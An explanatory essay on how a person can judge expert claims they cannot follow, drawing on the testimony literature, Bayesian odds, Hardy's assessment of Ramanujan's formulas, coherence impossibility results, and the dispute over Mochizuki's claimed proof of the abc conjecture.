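# How to judge a claim that is beyond one's own understanding

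## What it means to judge a claim one cannot follow

Most of what anyone believes about medicine, physics or the economy rests on someone else's word. Patients do not check the pharmacology behind a prescription, and physicists seldom repeat the experiments they build on. Philosophers discuss this reliance under the headings of testimony and expertise. In *Experts* (2001), Alvin Goldman named its central difficulty the *novice/expert problem*, which is how someone without expertise can tell which supposed expert to trust. In this report, the *judge* is the person or group deciding whether to accept a claim, and the *source* is whoever or whatever makes it, such as a doctor, a team of mathematicians or an AI system.

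The problem goes back at least to Plato's *Charmides* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1927), in which Socrates and Critias discuss whether temperance is a "science of science", a knowledge of what one knows and does not know. Socrates grants that this knowledge would be of great benefit, since people would leave each task to those who understood it, and a household or a city would run without error. But he doubts that a person with only this knowledge could tell a real doctor from a pretender (170d–e). Questions about knowledge in general would not help, because medicine differs from other sciences in its subject, health and disease. The examiner would have to watch the doctor deal with the sick and judge whether his statements were true and his treatment right, which only another doctor could do. Socrates concludes that people can recognize competence only in their own craft.

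### Is a layperson's trust blind?

John Hardwig, in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), is nearly as pessimistic about what a layperson can check, but he defends the layperson's trust anyway. A layperson who believes that relativity is correct has not done the inquiry that would supply the evidence and cannot assess the evidence physicists offer. She may be unable to do the inquiry or even to understand the evidence. Hardwig says he is in this position himself, having struggled unsuccessfully with freshman calculus. The layperson can still have good reasons to believe that physicists have good reasons for accepting relativity, and Hardwig holds that this makes her belief rational. Otherwise, we would have to say that people become less rational as their culture learns more, since nobody can hold all the evidence. Experts depend on each other in the same way. One of his examples is a particle physics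 paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

The word "blind" comes from a later paper by Hardwig (1991). As Kappel explains in *Believing on Trust* (2014), Hardwig thinks that knowledge on trust may depend on reasons that the knower does not have and only knows that others have. Goldman takes "blind" to imply that a layperson cannot be rational in trusting an expert, and he rejects that implication. A novice may lack the expert's reasons for a conclusion and still have her own reasons for thinking that the expert's reasons are good, or better than a rival's.

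This is a little unfair to Hardwig. He said in 1985 that such a belief is rational, and, as Goldman notes, he at first wrote only of trust that is "at least partially blind". The real disagreement seems to be about how finely a layperson can distinguish between experts. Hardwig thinks good questions will expose only the more obvious quacks. On his view, a rational layperson mostly defers to experts instead of making up her own mind, a position close to what later philosophers call preemption. When the best experts disagree, she has to suspend belief or decide on some nonrational basis.

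Goldman thinks she can sometimes do better, and he compares her to a juror who did not see the crime but can find out whether a witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. Similar checks are almost certainly possible with experts, though it is unclear how often, and Goldman does not say that they are easy.

### Three ways for a claim to be out of reach

Hardwig and Goldman mostly consider a judge who lacks the training or time to follow a claim. Someone else can follow it, and the judge might too with enough years and talent, but the judge must decide before then.

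A claim can also be out of reach because the argument for it is too long for anyone to read through and check. The four colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing it to a finite set of configurations, which a computer then checked. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes them as saying that a reader faced 50 pages of text and diagrams, 85 more pages with almost 2,500 further diagrams, 400 pages of microfiche and about 1,200 hours of computer time. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) recounts the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko's argument that accepting such a proof let an empirical element into mathematics.

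In 2016, forty years after the four colour proof, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek produced a much longer one. They proved that however one sorts the positive whole numbers into two groups, at least one group will contain a Pythagorean triple (three numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, that satisfy a² + b² = c²). A program checked the proof, which fills almost 200 terabytes and which nobody has read.

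Hardwig held that a chain of appeals to authority is sound only if it ends with someone who possesses the evidence. This chain ends with a *certificate*, a file that a machine can check step by step without anyone understanding it, and the program that checks it. The judge now has to trust that program, which is demanding in itself. *The Siren Call* also quotes the mathematician Oscar Lanford's rule for computer-assisted proofs, that one must prove the program correct and understand how the computer rounds numbers and how its operating system works.

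The most radical possibility is that human minds cannot form the concepts needed to understand a claim. Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), calls this *cognitive closure*. A type of mind is closed to a property or theory if its concept-forming procedures do not allow it to grasp that property or theory. A monkey may grasp things that a rat cannot, but it presumably cannot form the concept of an electron, even though electrons are real. McGinn sees no reason why humans should be free of such limits. He thinks that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness and that people will never grasp it, much as five-year-olds cannot grasp relativity. A mind closed to an explanation can still notice that there is something to explain, so it may remain puzzled forever.

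The physicist David Deutsch denies that human understanding has any such limit. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he argues that all thinking is computation, and that any computer with a universal set of elementary operations can emulate the computations of any other. He concludes that human brains can think anything that an artificial general intelligence can, except for limits of speed and memory, which technology can make equal. In an earlier book, *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that a part of reality that only superhuman minds could explain would be no better than the supernatural.

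The weak step is the one from emulating to understanding. Readers challenged it in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a forum discussion of the book. One pointed out that with an endless notebook and endless time he could probably compute a value of the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast, without understanding the result. A defender replied that Deutsch does not equate computing with explaining. If that is right, the universality of computers no longer supports the conclusion that people can explain everything, and that conclusion needs some other support.

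McGinn's case has a gap too, since he admits that a long history of failure is "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive". Vlerick and Boudry, in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), object that a theory can defy human intuition without being beyond human reach. Quantum mechanics may be such a theory. A Scientific American opinion piece, *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, treats it as a sign that science is reaching the limits of the mind, since physicists embraced it because it works and not because it makes sense. But physicists did discover the theory, write it down and teach it to students, so it is not beyond them in the way that the electron is beyond monkeys.

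The question is open, but a judge can usually make a decision without settling it, because someone who would need a thousand years to follow an explanation is no better able to follow it this week than someone who lacks the concepts. The answer does affect whether it is worth asking the source to teach.

### Assessing the claim and assessing the source

A judge can be justified in accepting a claim directly or indirectly, a distinction Goldman draws for the case of two experts in a debate. Direct justification requires the judge to have good grounds for the argument's premises, see that they support the conclusion, and believe the conclusion for that reason. This is difficult because expert arguments consist largely of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth a novice cannot determine. Some statements are exoteric, meaning that a novice can check them, perhaps only later, but these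 are rarely enough to establish the conclusion on their own.

A judge who takes the indirect route reasons about the source. For example, one expert may rebut every piece of evidence her opponent offers, while the opponent never manages to rebut hers. A novice cannot tell whether the rebuttals are any good, but the pattern is some sign of superior knowledge, which makes a true conclusion more likely. Goldman cautions that speed and polish can give the same impression, and debaters and well-coached witnesses practise both. The other four kinds of evidence he lists for a novice concern the experts rather than their arguments: who agrees with them, who vouches for them, what they stand to gain, and how they have done before.

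People who judge a claim they cannot follow mostly check the source's other statements where they can, and use the results to decide how far to trust the rest. If a source makes twenty statements and the judge can check three, the results count for or against the other seventeen. Socrates concluded that such a judge could not check the claim directly, but he did not consider this mixture of checking statements and judging the source.

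The indirect route cannot give someone an understanding of the claim, however much evidence they have about its source. Thomas Grundmann, in *Experts* (a chapter that shares Goldman's title), imagines a man called Max who knows no advanced mathematics but has a world-famous mathematician for a friend, who answers his questions at once. Max's beliefs about mathematics are almost always true, but he does not understand them and could not prove any of them.

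### Five criteria

*Credibility* is how likely a claim is to be true, given what the person judging it knows about its source and about who agrees or disagrees. In Goldman's example, a stranger in the street states a sophisticated mathematical proposition. The proposition is much more credible if the stranger turns out to be a mathematics professor than if the stranger is a nine-year-old.

*Comprehensibility* is how far the judge can follow the grounds of the claim. Comprehensibility and credibility do not imply each other. Hubert and Malfatti point out in *Towards Ideal Understanding* (2023) that an atheist like Richard Dawkins can follow the reasoning behind creationism while rejecting it. Mathematicians do not doubt the four colour theorem, but according to *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) they are still looking for a proof that explains why four colours suffice.

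*Coherence* is how well the parts of a claim fit with each other and with what people already know. Hubert and Malfatti discuss the suggestion that aliens killed Isaac Newton with laser guns. People can dismiss it without investigating Newton's death, because it conflicts with what they already believe about how people die and who has visited the Earth. Coherence alone doesn't show that a claim is true, however, since a careful liar can make a false claim coherent.

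*Communicability* is whether the source can pass its grounds or its skill on to less able minds. Grundmann observes that a pupil does not understand why something happens just by being told the reason, and that some experts cannot teach. He imagines a logician who writes all his proofs in a private notation. Even if the proofs are perfect, nobody else can use them without learning the notation.

*Applicability* is whether anyone can use the claim in a way that the judge can see succeed or fail. Hardwig believes without evidence that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He can have it rebuilt and drive the car. If it still stalls, he has learned something about the diagnosis, and possibly about the mechanic, without learning anything about engines. Socrates's argument in the *Charmides* has a small gap here. He assumes that only a doctor can tell whether a treatment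 was right, but patients can often tell whether they got better. One recovery proves very little, though, since many patients get better by themselves.

Someone judging a claim may end up believing it or only accepting it. *Acceptance* means treating a claim as settled for the purposes of reasoning or action. L. Jonathan Cohen, in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), described belief as a disposition to feel that something is true and acceptance as a policy of using it as a premise. People can choose to adopt such a policy, even though they cannot choose their beliefs at will. A defence lawyer accepts a client's innocence for the length of a trial, whatever she privately thinks. Institutions do the same. When Thomas Hales submitted his computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, the referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* worked on it for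 years. According to *The Referee Was Right*, they reported that they were "99% certain" and could not check all the computations. The journal still had to either publish the proof or not, and it chose to publish.

### How much an assertion should move the judge

Probability theory gives a way to combine what the judge thinks of the claim with what she thinks of the source. In its odds form, Bayes' rule is:

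odds after the assertion = odds before the assertion × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here the evidence is that the source asserts the claim.

Suppose the judge gives a surprising claim a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, before anyone vouches for it. The source asserts claims of this kind 95% of the time when they are true and 5% of the time when they are false, so the likelihood ratio is 95/5, or 19. Once the source asserts the claim, the odds become 19 to 99, which is a probability of 19/118, or about 16%.

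The probability that the claim is true is about 16%, though many people expect an answer near 95%. Out of 10,000 such claims, 100 are true, and the source asserts 95 of them. It also asserts 495 of the 9,900 false ones, so only 95 of its 590 assertions are correct. The source is good, but most of its assertions in this area are false because false claims far outnumber true ones. A probability of 16% is too low for belief, but it might be high enough to justify clearing a building after a bomb threat, which is one reason to decide separately whether to believe a claim and whether to act on it.

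David Hume made the same point without the arithmetic in 1748, in the section on miracles in his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*. He argued that a judge must weigh testimony against the improbability of what it reports, and that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be even more miraculous. In terms of odds, an assertion makes a claim more likely than not only when the likelihood ratio exceeds the odds against the claim. In the example, the ratio would have to exceed 99, and it would have to reach 1,881 to make the judge 95% confident.

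Richard Price, who had edited Bayes' essay for publication, argued in 1767 that Hume's principle proved too much, since people believe a newspaper's report of a winning lottery ticket even though the odds against any given ticket are enormous. The odds form of Bayes' theorem shows how Hume and Price can both be right. Suppose there are a million tickets, and the paper prints the correct number 95% of the time and otherwise a random wrong one. If a particular ticket lost, the chance that the paper would print its number is only about one in 20 million. The likelihood ratio is then about 19 million, and the reader should be 95% confident in the report. The ratio is so high because the paper could print any of almost a million wrong numbers, so it is unlikely to print this one by mistake. A source that only has to answer yes or no, such as on whether a proof is correct, has just one way to be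 wrong, so nothing offsets a low starting probability in this way.

In practice, the 5% is the hard figure to estimate. The judge's opinion of the claim supplies the starting odds, but not the share of false claims that the source asserts. Ideally, that comes from a *track record* of past claims by the same source, scored against outcomes the judge can recognise. Without one, the judge has to guess, and the answer is sensitive to the guess. The 16% would rise to 49% if the source asserted 1% of false claims instead of 5%, and would fall to less than 5% if it asserted 20% of them.

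## Ramanujan's letters to Hardy: sampling claims and testing how they fit together

In January 1913 the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy received a letter from Srinivasa Ramanujan, an accounts clerk at the Madras Port Trust. It contained pages of formulas but no proofs. Ramanujan wrote that he had no university education and that the local mathematicians could not understand him in his "higher flights". In *How much of Ramanujan's work has been lost?*, Berndt counts 67 results in the surviving pages and thinks that at least two pages are missing.

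Others saw Ramanujan's work before Hardy did. Hardy's friend C. P. Snow wrote that two eminent English mathematicians had returned Ramanujan's manuscripts without comment. According to Hardy's obituary of Ramanujan, *Srinivasa Ramanujan* (1921), a journal editor in India sent back one of his articles more than once because ordinary readers could hardly follow it. Some of his claims sounded mad. He had told an earlier correspondent that 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + … = −1/12 under his theory. Mathematicians now know a good sense in which this is true, but a reader who checked it against school arithmetic would have stopped reading.

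### How Hardy sorted the formulas

According to IMSc, a mathematics institute in Chennai, Hardy at first took Ramanujan for a fraud. But only a genius could have faked such theorems, and Hardy began to wonder whether a fraud of genius was more or less likely than an unknown mathematician of genius. After dinner he took the pages to his collaborator J. E. Littlewood, and before midnight they had decided that Ramanujan was not a fraud.

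Hardy gave his own account in a 1936 lecture, which he reprinted in *Ramanujan* (1940). He picked fifteen formulas from the letters as fairly representative and described how they struck him. He first looked for anything he recognised. One formula gives the area under a bell-shaped curve as a continued fraction, which is a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on without end:

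∫₀^a e^(−x²) dx = √π/2 − e^(−a²)/(2a + 1/(a + 2/(2a + 3/(a + 4/(2a + …)))))

This was a classical result, which Laplace had found and Jacobi had first properly proved. Hardy was an expert on integrals and thought he could probably prove some of the others himself. He managed it for this one, among others, though with "a good deal more trouble" than he had expected:

∫₀^∞ dx / ((1 + x²)(1 + r²x²)(1 + r⁴x²)…) = π / (2(1 + r + r³ + r⁶ + r¹⁰ + …))

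Three formulas defeated him completely, and he had never seen anything like them. One was:

1/(1 + e^(−2π)/(1 + e^(−4π)/(1 + …))) = (√((5 + √5)/2) − (√5 + 1)/2) · e^(2π/5)

Anyone with a calculator can find that both sides are about 0.998136, but that does not explain why they are equal or how anyone thought of the formula. Hardy believed these formulas anyway. He said they must be true because otherwise "no one would have had the imagination to invent them". He also considered whether the writer might be dishonest, and decided that "great mathematicians are commoner than thieves or humbugs of such incredible skill".

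This is a good argument about the author, since a crank could fill a page with false formulas, but probably not with ones like these. It is a weaker argument about any particular formula, because great mathematicians also write down false ones. Hardy was also telling the story more than twenty years later, when he knew how it had ended, and he admitted he could not be impartial about Ramanujan.

Hardy acted more cautiously in 1913 than his later account of his beliefs would suggest. IMSc recounts that on 3 February, before replying to Ramanujan, he wrote to the India Office in London about bringing him to Cambridge. His reply of 8 February, quoted in MacTutor's *8th February*, told Ramanujan that it was "essential that I should see proofs". So Hardy accepted very quickly that Ramanujan was worth a scholarship, but he did not yet accept the theorems as established. Treating these as separate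 questions seems right to me, since a wasted scholarship would have cost little, while a false theorem can undermine later work that relies on it.

### What turned out to be false

Of Hardy's fifteen formulas, one was false and one was misleading. By 1936 other mathematicians had verified the rest. The false one concerns the series 1/(1 − 2x + 2x⁴ − 2x⁹ + …), which begins 1 + 2x + 4x² + 8x³ + 14x⁴ when written out in powers of x. Ramanujan claimed that the coefficient of xⁿ is the whole number nearest to

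(1/4n) · (cosh π√n − sinh π√n / (π√n))

This works for every n from 1 to 19. At n = 20 the coefficient is 7,336, but the expression is about 7,336.52, which rounds to 7,337. Hardy called the expression a genuine approximation, though not nearly as close as Ramanujan imagined. The error was one of Ramanujan's most fruitful, because it led to all his joint work with Hardy on partitions, the ways of writing a number as a sum.

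His claims about prime numbers were further off. He wrote that he had a function for the number of primes below x which, up to 100 million, generally gave no error and sometimes an error of 1 or 2. Hardy compared it with the known counts:

| x | Primes below x | Error of Ramanujan's function |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000,000 | 216,816 | 0 |
| 5,000,000 | 348,513 | −64 |
| 10,000,000 | 664,579 | +88 |
| 100,000,000 | 5,761,455 | +97 |

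The largest error Hardy knew of was 228, at x = 90 million. That is tiny relative to the count, but much larger than 1 or 2, and the claim that the error stays bounded as x grows is false. Ramanujan gave comparisons only for x = 50, 300 and 1,000, where his function was within 0.2 of the true count.

Hardy's explanation was that Ramanujan did not know the theory of functions of a complex variable. Bernhard Riemann had shown in the nineteenth century that the primes depend on the zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … extended to complex values of s. An exact formula for the number of primes up to x has a smooth main part and a correction for each complex value of s at which the zeta function is zero. These corrections rise and fall as x grows. Ramanujan had found the smooth part, apparently without help, but left out the corrections. Hardy wrote that Ramanujan's theory was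 what the truth might be "if the Zeta-function had no complex zeros".

Ramanujan did have an argument, which he showed Hardy in Cambridge. At one step he treated the sum

log 2 · (2e^(−2y) + 4e^(−4y) + 8e^(−8y) + …)

as if it behaved like the corresponding integral, which gets ever closer to 1/y, in proportion, as y shrinks. The sum actually keeps oscillating around 1/y, by about one part in 100,000. A calculation to four figures would not reveal this. When Hardy disputed the step, Ramanujan produced an amended formula that included the oscillation.

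Better-trained mathematicians had gone wrong in the same field. Gauss thought it very likely that the number of primes below x is always less than an approximation called the logarithmic integral, and this held for every x anyone had checked. Littlewood proved in 1912 that it fails infinitely often, though Hardy doubted that anyone would ever see an example. When Hardy and Littlewood read Ramanujan's letter, they therefore knew why numerical evidence about primes can mislead.

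### Spot checks

In his second letter, Ramanujan held back his methods because he expected Hardy to point him to the lunatic asylum if he explained them. He instead asked Hardy to verify the results and, if they agreed with Hardy's own, to grant that "there may be some truths in my fundamental basis". In an April letter, *S. Ramanujan to G.H. Hardy* (1913), he added that he had found nobody in eight years to appreciate his method, and that he hesitated to explain it because it was so new.

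It is possible to say how much such a test is worth. Suppose that a fraction f of a source's claims is false, and that the judge checks n of them at random. Each check has a probability of 1 − f of landing on a true claim, so for a long list of claims:

probability of missing every error = (1 − f)^n

If 10% of the claims are false, the chance that 20 random checks all pass is 0.9^20, or about 12%. The judge needs 29 checks to bring that chance below 5%, or 299 if only 1% of the claims are false. Spot checks can therefore expose a source that is often wrong, but they are poor at ruling out rare errors. They were enough for Hardy's immediate purpose, since Ramanujan would have deserved his scholarship even if a tenth of his formulas had been false.

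The formula assumes that the judge picks the claims at random, but Ramanujan himself picked the theorems in his letters as examples from a larger stock. If he sent the ones he was surest of, the judge would learn little about the rest of his notebooks by checking them. A dishonest source could mislead the judge much more by surrounding one profitable falsehood with true statements that are easy to verify.

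An honest source can also mislead a judge if the claims she can check are the easy ones. Suppose she can check 80 out of 100 claims. If all 80 are true and half of the other 20 are false, the overall error rate is 10%, but she will find no errors even if she checks all 80.

Hardy was partly in this position. About six of his fifteen formulas were already in print, close to things he had proved, or ones he could prove himself, and all six were correct. Even a random sample of six would have missed both faulty formulas about a third of the time, and his sample was not random. Most of the six were integrals, which Hardy knew best and where Ramanujan was also reliable, so their correctness was hardly evidence for Ramanujan's claims about prime numbers. A judge in this position should keep a separate score for each subject and be slow to assume that a good score in one applies to another.

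Results the judge already knows can serve as test questions, but only if the source did not already have the answers. Hardy estimated that about two-thirds of the best work Ramanujan did in India was rediscovery. In 1913 he could not tell how much of it Ramanujan had read somewhere. He later used gaps in Ramanujan's knowledge to work out which books Ramanujan could not have seen. Only one book in the Madras library explained Riemann's work on primes, and Ramanujan could hardly have read it, because it stressed the complex zeros that he left out.

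Repeating a check that the source has already made is not much use either. Hardy says that Ramanujan worked from numerical examples far more than most modern mathematicians did. A false formula that he believed was therefore likely to hold in small cases, like the rule that first fails at n = 20. Someone who tested that rule only up to n = 10 would have been wrongly reassured.

One remedy is for the judge to ask a question of her own. Hardy asked how large the error was in another of Ramanujan's claims, the misleading one about how many numbers up to x are squares or sums of two squares. Ramanujan replied that it was of the order of √(x/log x). The true error is far larger, but Hardy could not check the answer then, and as late as 1921 he wrote that nobody knew the correct order.

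Checks can also be wrong. Hardy's table gives 50,847,478 primes below one billion, a figure that one mathematician had calculated and another had confirmed. The correct number is 50,847,534.

### Agreement as evidence

Hardy also considered how the formulas fit together. He thought several of the series must be special cases of more general theorems, and that Ramanujan was "keeping a great deal up his sleeve". People naturally count this kind of fit in a source's favour, and philosophers have tried to work out when they should.

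They first need a way to measure it. Tomoji Shogenji proposed in 1999 that the coherence of two claims A and B is

P(A and B) / (P(A) · P(B))

The value is 1 if the claims are independent, more than 1 if each makes the other more likely, and less than 1 if each makes the other less likely. Suppose there are 100 equally likely suspects for a crime and two witnesses both name Steve. The value is 0.01/(0.01 × 0.01), or 100. With ten suspects it would be only 10, because agreeing on one name out of ten is less striking. Another measure divides the probability that both claims are true by the probability that at least one is, and gives 1 in both cases, since the witnesses agree completely in each. Philosophers have not settled on a single measure.

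The witness model comes from the philosopher C. I. Lewis. In a 1946 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, he considered unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report alone may be weak evidence. But a false witness could tell any of a huge number of stories, so several would be very unlikely to tell the same one unless it were true. The newspaper's lottery number was believable for much the same reason.

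Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, uses a model that makes this easy to calculate. Each witness is either completely reliable or completely unreliable, and the judge does not know which. Suppose each has a 30% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable witness names one of the 100 suspects at random. A witness then names Steve with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.307 if he is guilty, and 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007 if he is innocent. The likelihood ratio is about 44, so one witness who names Steve raises the probability of his guilt from 1% to 31%. A second independent witness who also names him raises it to 95%.

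Suppose that one person wrote both statements and put the same name in each. The second statement would match the first whether or not Steve was guilty, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 31%. Twenty more statements by the same author would not change it. Shogenji's measure is still 100 for the two statements, because it depends only on what they assert.

Claims can fit together and still be wrong, as Ramanujan's claims about primes did. In his second letter he gave three expressions for the number of primes below x, one an integral and two series. Hardy showed that all three are equivalent as approximations. A reader who calculated all three and saw them agree might have felt encouraged, but they agreed because they came from the same theory, and they shared its error.

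Confirming some of an author's claims can still support the others, because it is evidence that the author is reliable. When Hardy proved one of Ramanujan's integrals, he gained more reason to believe the ones he had not proved, and he would have even if the integrals had been mathematically unrelated.

Lewis held that agreement is worthless unless each witness has some initial credibility. Laurence BonJour denied this in 1985, but in the standard probabilistic treatment Lewis was right. If the witnesses in the example have no chance of being reliable, each names Steve with probability 0.01 whether he is guilty or innocent, so his probability of guilt stays at 1% however many of them agree.

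### The impossibility results

Two results show that no measure of coherence can guarantee that more coherent reports are more likely to be true, even when the sources are independent and somewhat credible and other things are equal.

Olsson's proof holds the reliability of the witnesses fixed and varies how probable their story was beforehand. His model gives these probabilities that Steve is guilty once two independent witnesses have named him:

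| Chance that each witness is reliable | 100 suspects | 10 suspects |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 95% | 76% |
| 2% | 9% | 14% |

When the witnesses are fairly reliable, their agreement is more convincing with 100 suspects, because they would be less likely to agree by chance. The order reverses when they are nearly worthless, because the low starting probability then matters more. A measure of coherence based only on what the witnesses said cannot change with their reliability, so if it ranks one case above the other, it will be wrong in one row of the table. The overlap measure avoids this error here by giving both cases the same score, but then it does not distinguish between them.

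An obvious objection is that the comparison is unfair, since the story was ten times as likely to begin with when there were ten suspects. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, avoid it by fixing the starting probability as well. They compare two sets of three reports, each with a 5% prior chance of being entirely true. The sets differ in how they are likely to go wrong:

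| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one report false | 30% | 20% |
| Exactly two false | 10% | 70% |
| All three false | 55% | 5% |

They score reliability from 0 to 1, where 0.9 means that a source is ten times as likely to report something if it is true as if it is false. At 0.9, set B has a 65% chance of being entirely true, compared with 61% for set A. At 0.5, set A has the higher chance, 17% compared with 15%. Good sources rarely make two or three mistakes together, so the main risk is a single false report, which is more likely in set A. With poor sources, two false reports become a serious possibility, and they are much more likely in set B.

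### What coherentists say in reply

Coherentists, who think that beliefs are justified by fitting together, have mostly disputed what it means for other things to be equal. Meijs and Douven (2007) question the assumptions behind both results. There is some room for dispute, since the two proofs hold different things fixed. But Olsson warns in his Stanford Encyclopedia entry that with enough conditions, the link between coherence and truth would hold by definition and no longer be interesting.

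A more modest reply is that a guide can be useful without always being right. Angere (2008), in *Coherence as a heuristic*, treats measures of coherence as rules of thumb. In his simulations, higher coherence usually went with higher probability. Stephan Hartmann, who had helped prove one of the impossibility results, later defended a similar position. Hartmann and Trpin (2023), in *Why Coherence Matters*, generated random sets of claims and tested how well coherence separated the sets that were entirely true from the others. Coherence did better than chance, and their own new measure was among the best.

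In the simulations, however, each claim had to be positively correlated with a true piece of evidence. Hartmann and Trpin included this condition because a fairy tale can be highly coherent without any connection to reality. Hardy's proofs and the formulas he recognised gave him such a connection for Ramanujan's integrals, but not for the claims about primes.

Coherence may be more useful for detecting errors. In *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry*, Trpin and Justin simulate agents who take a drop in coherence as a sign that something has gone wrong, even when they cannot tell what. This would not have exposed the error in Ramanujan's theory of primes, because his three formulas agreed with each other. Checking the formulas against published counts of primes would have exposed it at 10 million or 100 million, but not at 3 million.

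## Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture: what outsiders can conclude when experts disagree

Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University announced in 2012 that he had proved the abc conjecture. His proof fills about 500 pages, and the experts who have studied it disagree about whether it works. Few mathematicians can check it the way Hardy could check Ramanujan's formulas, by comparing them with published tables or proving some of them himself. Everyone else has to decide which experts to believe, or suspend judgment.

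### The conjecture

Let a and b be positive whole numbers that share no prime factor, and let c be their sum. Let d be the product of all the different primes that divide a, b or c, each used once. For 4 + 21 = 25, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, so d is 210. Usually d is larger than c, as it is here. But for 5 + 27 = 32, the only primes are 2, 3 and 5, so d is 30, less than 32.

There are infinitely many exceptions like this. In 1 + (9ⁿ − 1) = 9ⁿ, for example, 8 always divides the middle number but contributes only a single 2 to d, which keeps d below 9ⁿ. Joseph Oesterlé and David Masser conjectured in 1985 that the exceptions nearly disappear if d gets a small advantage. In the version given by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil (2012), in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, for every ε > 0 only finitely many triples satisfy

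c > d^(1 + ε)

If ε is 0.1, then 5 + 27 = 32 is no longer an exception, because 30^1.1 is about 42. The most extreme triple anyone has found is 2 + 6,436,341 = 6,436,343, where d is only 15,042 and c is about d^1.63.

A strong enough version of the conjecture would have many consequences, including a short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Suppose c were always less than d². A solution without common factors would have a d of at most xyz, which is less than z³. Then zⁿ would be less than z⁶, so n would be at most 5, and mathematicians had proved the theorem for n = 3, 4 and 5 by the 1820s. Andrew Wiles's proof in the 1990s took more than a hundred pages.

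### The dispute since 2012

Mochizuki calls his framework inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), and *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) gives a simplified picture of it. Raising numbers to the Nth power preserves multiplication, since (xy)^N = x^N · y^N, but not addition. IUT uses a map of this kind to join two copies of a number system, which share their multiplication but not their addition. The theory then reconstructs enough of both copies to compare sizes between them.

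The size that matters is the height h of an elliptic curve, a type of cubic equation that one can build from a, b and c. Roughly, h measures how large the numbers in the equation are. The joining map multiplies heights by N, and Mochizuki argues that this changes the height by no more than a modest error C. That would give

N · h ≤ h + C, and therefore h ≤ C/(N − 1)

In the full theory the error depends on the primes involved, and such a bound on h leads to the abc conjecture. The comparison of heights is Corollary 3.12 in the third of Mochizuki's four papers, and he derives it from Theorem 3.11.

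One error came to light within weeks. According to nLab's *Mochizuki's proof of abc*, the mathematician Vesselin Dimitrov found infinitely many counterexamples to a theorem in the fourth paper, assuming two standard conjectures, one of them a consequence of abc itself. Dimitrov could show that something was wrong without following the theory that led up to the theorem. Mochizuki acknowledged the problem and revised the paper.

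The rest was much harder to check. Mochizuki's supporters held workshops in Oxford in 2015 and Kyoto in 2016, but most visitors went home confused. His colleague Go Yamashita wrote a survey, *A Proof of the abc Conjecture after Mochizuki*, which he meant to be as self-contained as possible. In a blog discussion in December 2017, the Stanford number theorist Brian Conrad wrote that several experts had contacted him separately to say they could not follow the proof of Corollary 3.12.

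In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two German specialists in the field, spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki. They then wrote a short report, *Why abc is still a conjecture*. In the simplified picture, they objected that the two copies are the same number system with different labels, and that the factor N drops out if one keeps consistent track of how sizes in the two copies correspond. That leaves h ≤ h + C, which is true of every h and so puts no bound on it. Mochizuki replied that the labels are essential, and that Scholze and Stix had removed the content of his theory by simplifying it.

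Neither side has changed its position since. *Controversial math proof divides experts in bitter academic dispute* reports that a journal Mochizuki edits published the papers in 2021. He had stepped aside while colleagues handled them.

### Where things stand in December 2026

Two groups are trying to put the theory into Lean, a programming language in which a small program can check every step of a proof. One is Project LANA, led by Fumiharu Kato of ZEN University in Japan, which began preparing in 2023. According to *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), ZEN University's summary of the project's July 2026 interim report, many members still cannot see how Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11. Mochizuki treats two calculations of one quantity as "tautologically equivalent" without clearly explaining why they are. The project has not decided whether this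 is a real gap or whether its members do not understand the theory deeply enough, and it suspends judgment on whether IUT proves abc.

Mochizuki leads the other effort. In April 2026 he described five stages of work and said his group was early in the first, with code not yet ready for release. This stage covers only the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12. If it succeeds, Lean will have confirmed that the corollary follows from the theorem as entered in Lean, but the theorem itself will still need a proof. Mochizuki himself says the second stage, which is meant to prove Theorem 3.11, is the one of real interest.

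The theorem is in dispute too. Kirti Joshi, a mathematician at the University of Arizona, thinks Mochizuki has not proved it. Mochizuki's argument compares and averages over many versions of a certain structure, and Joshi argues in his *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (2025) that Mochizuki never clearly establishes that more than one version exists. Joshi believes his own theory fills this gap, but he has not persuaded either camp.

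Someone else may settle the conjecture first. On 7 December 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and a colleague had proved abc and other famous conjectures, working "heavily heavily" with the company's AI model, Claude. As of 8 December they had released the statements but not the proofs. Hunt (2026), in *Levent Alpöge*, counts 41 Lean files with placeholders instead of proofs. The announced version of abc has explicit constants, according to 鹭羽 (2026), in *Claude一口气连破8大世纪猜想，横扫数论界*, so anyone can at least test it against known triples.

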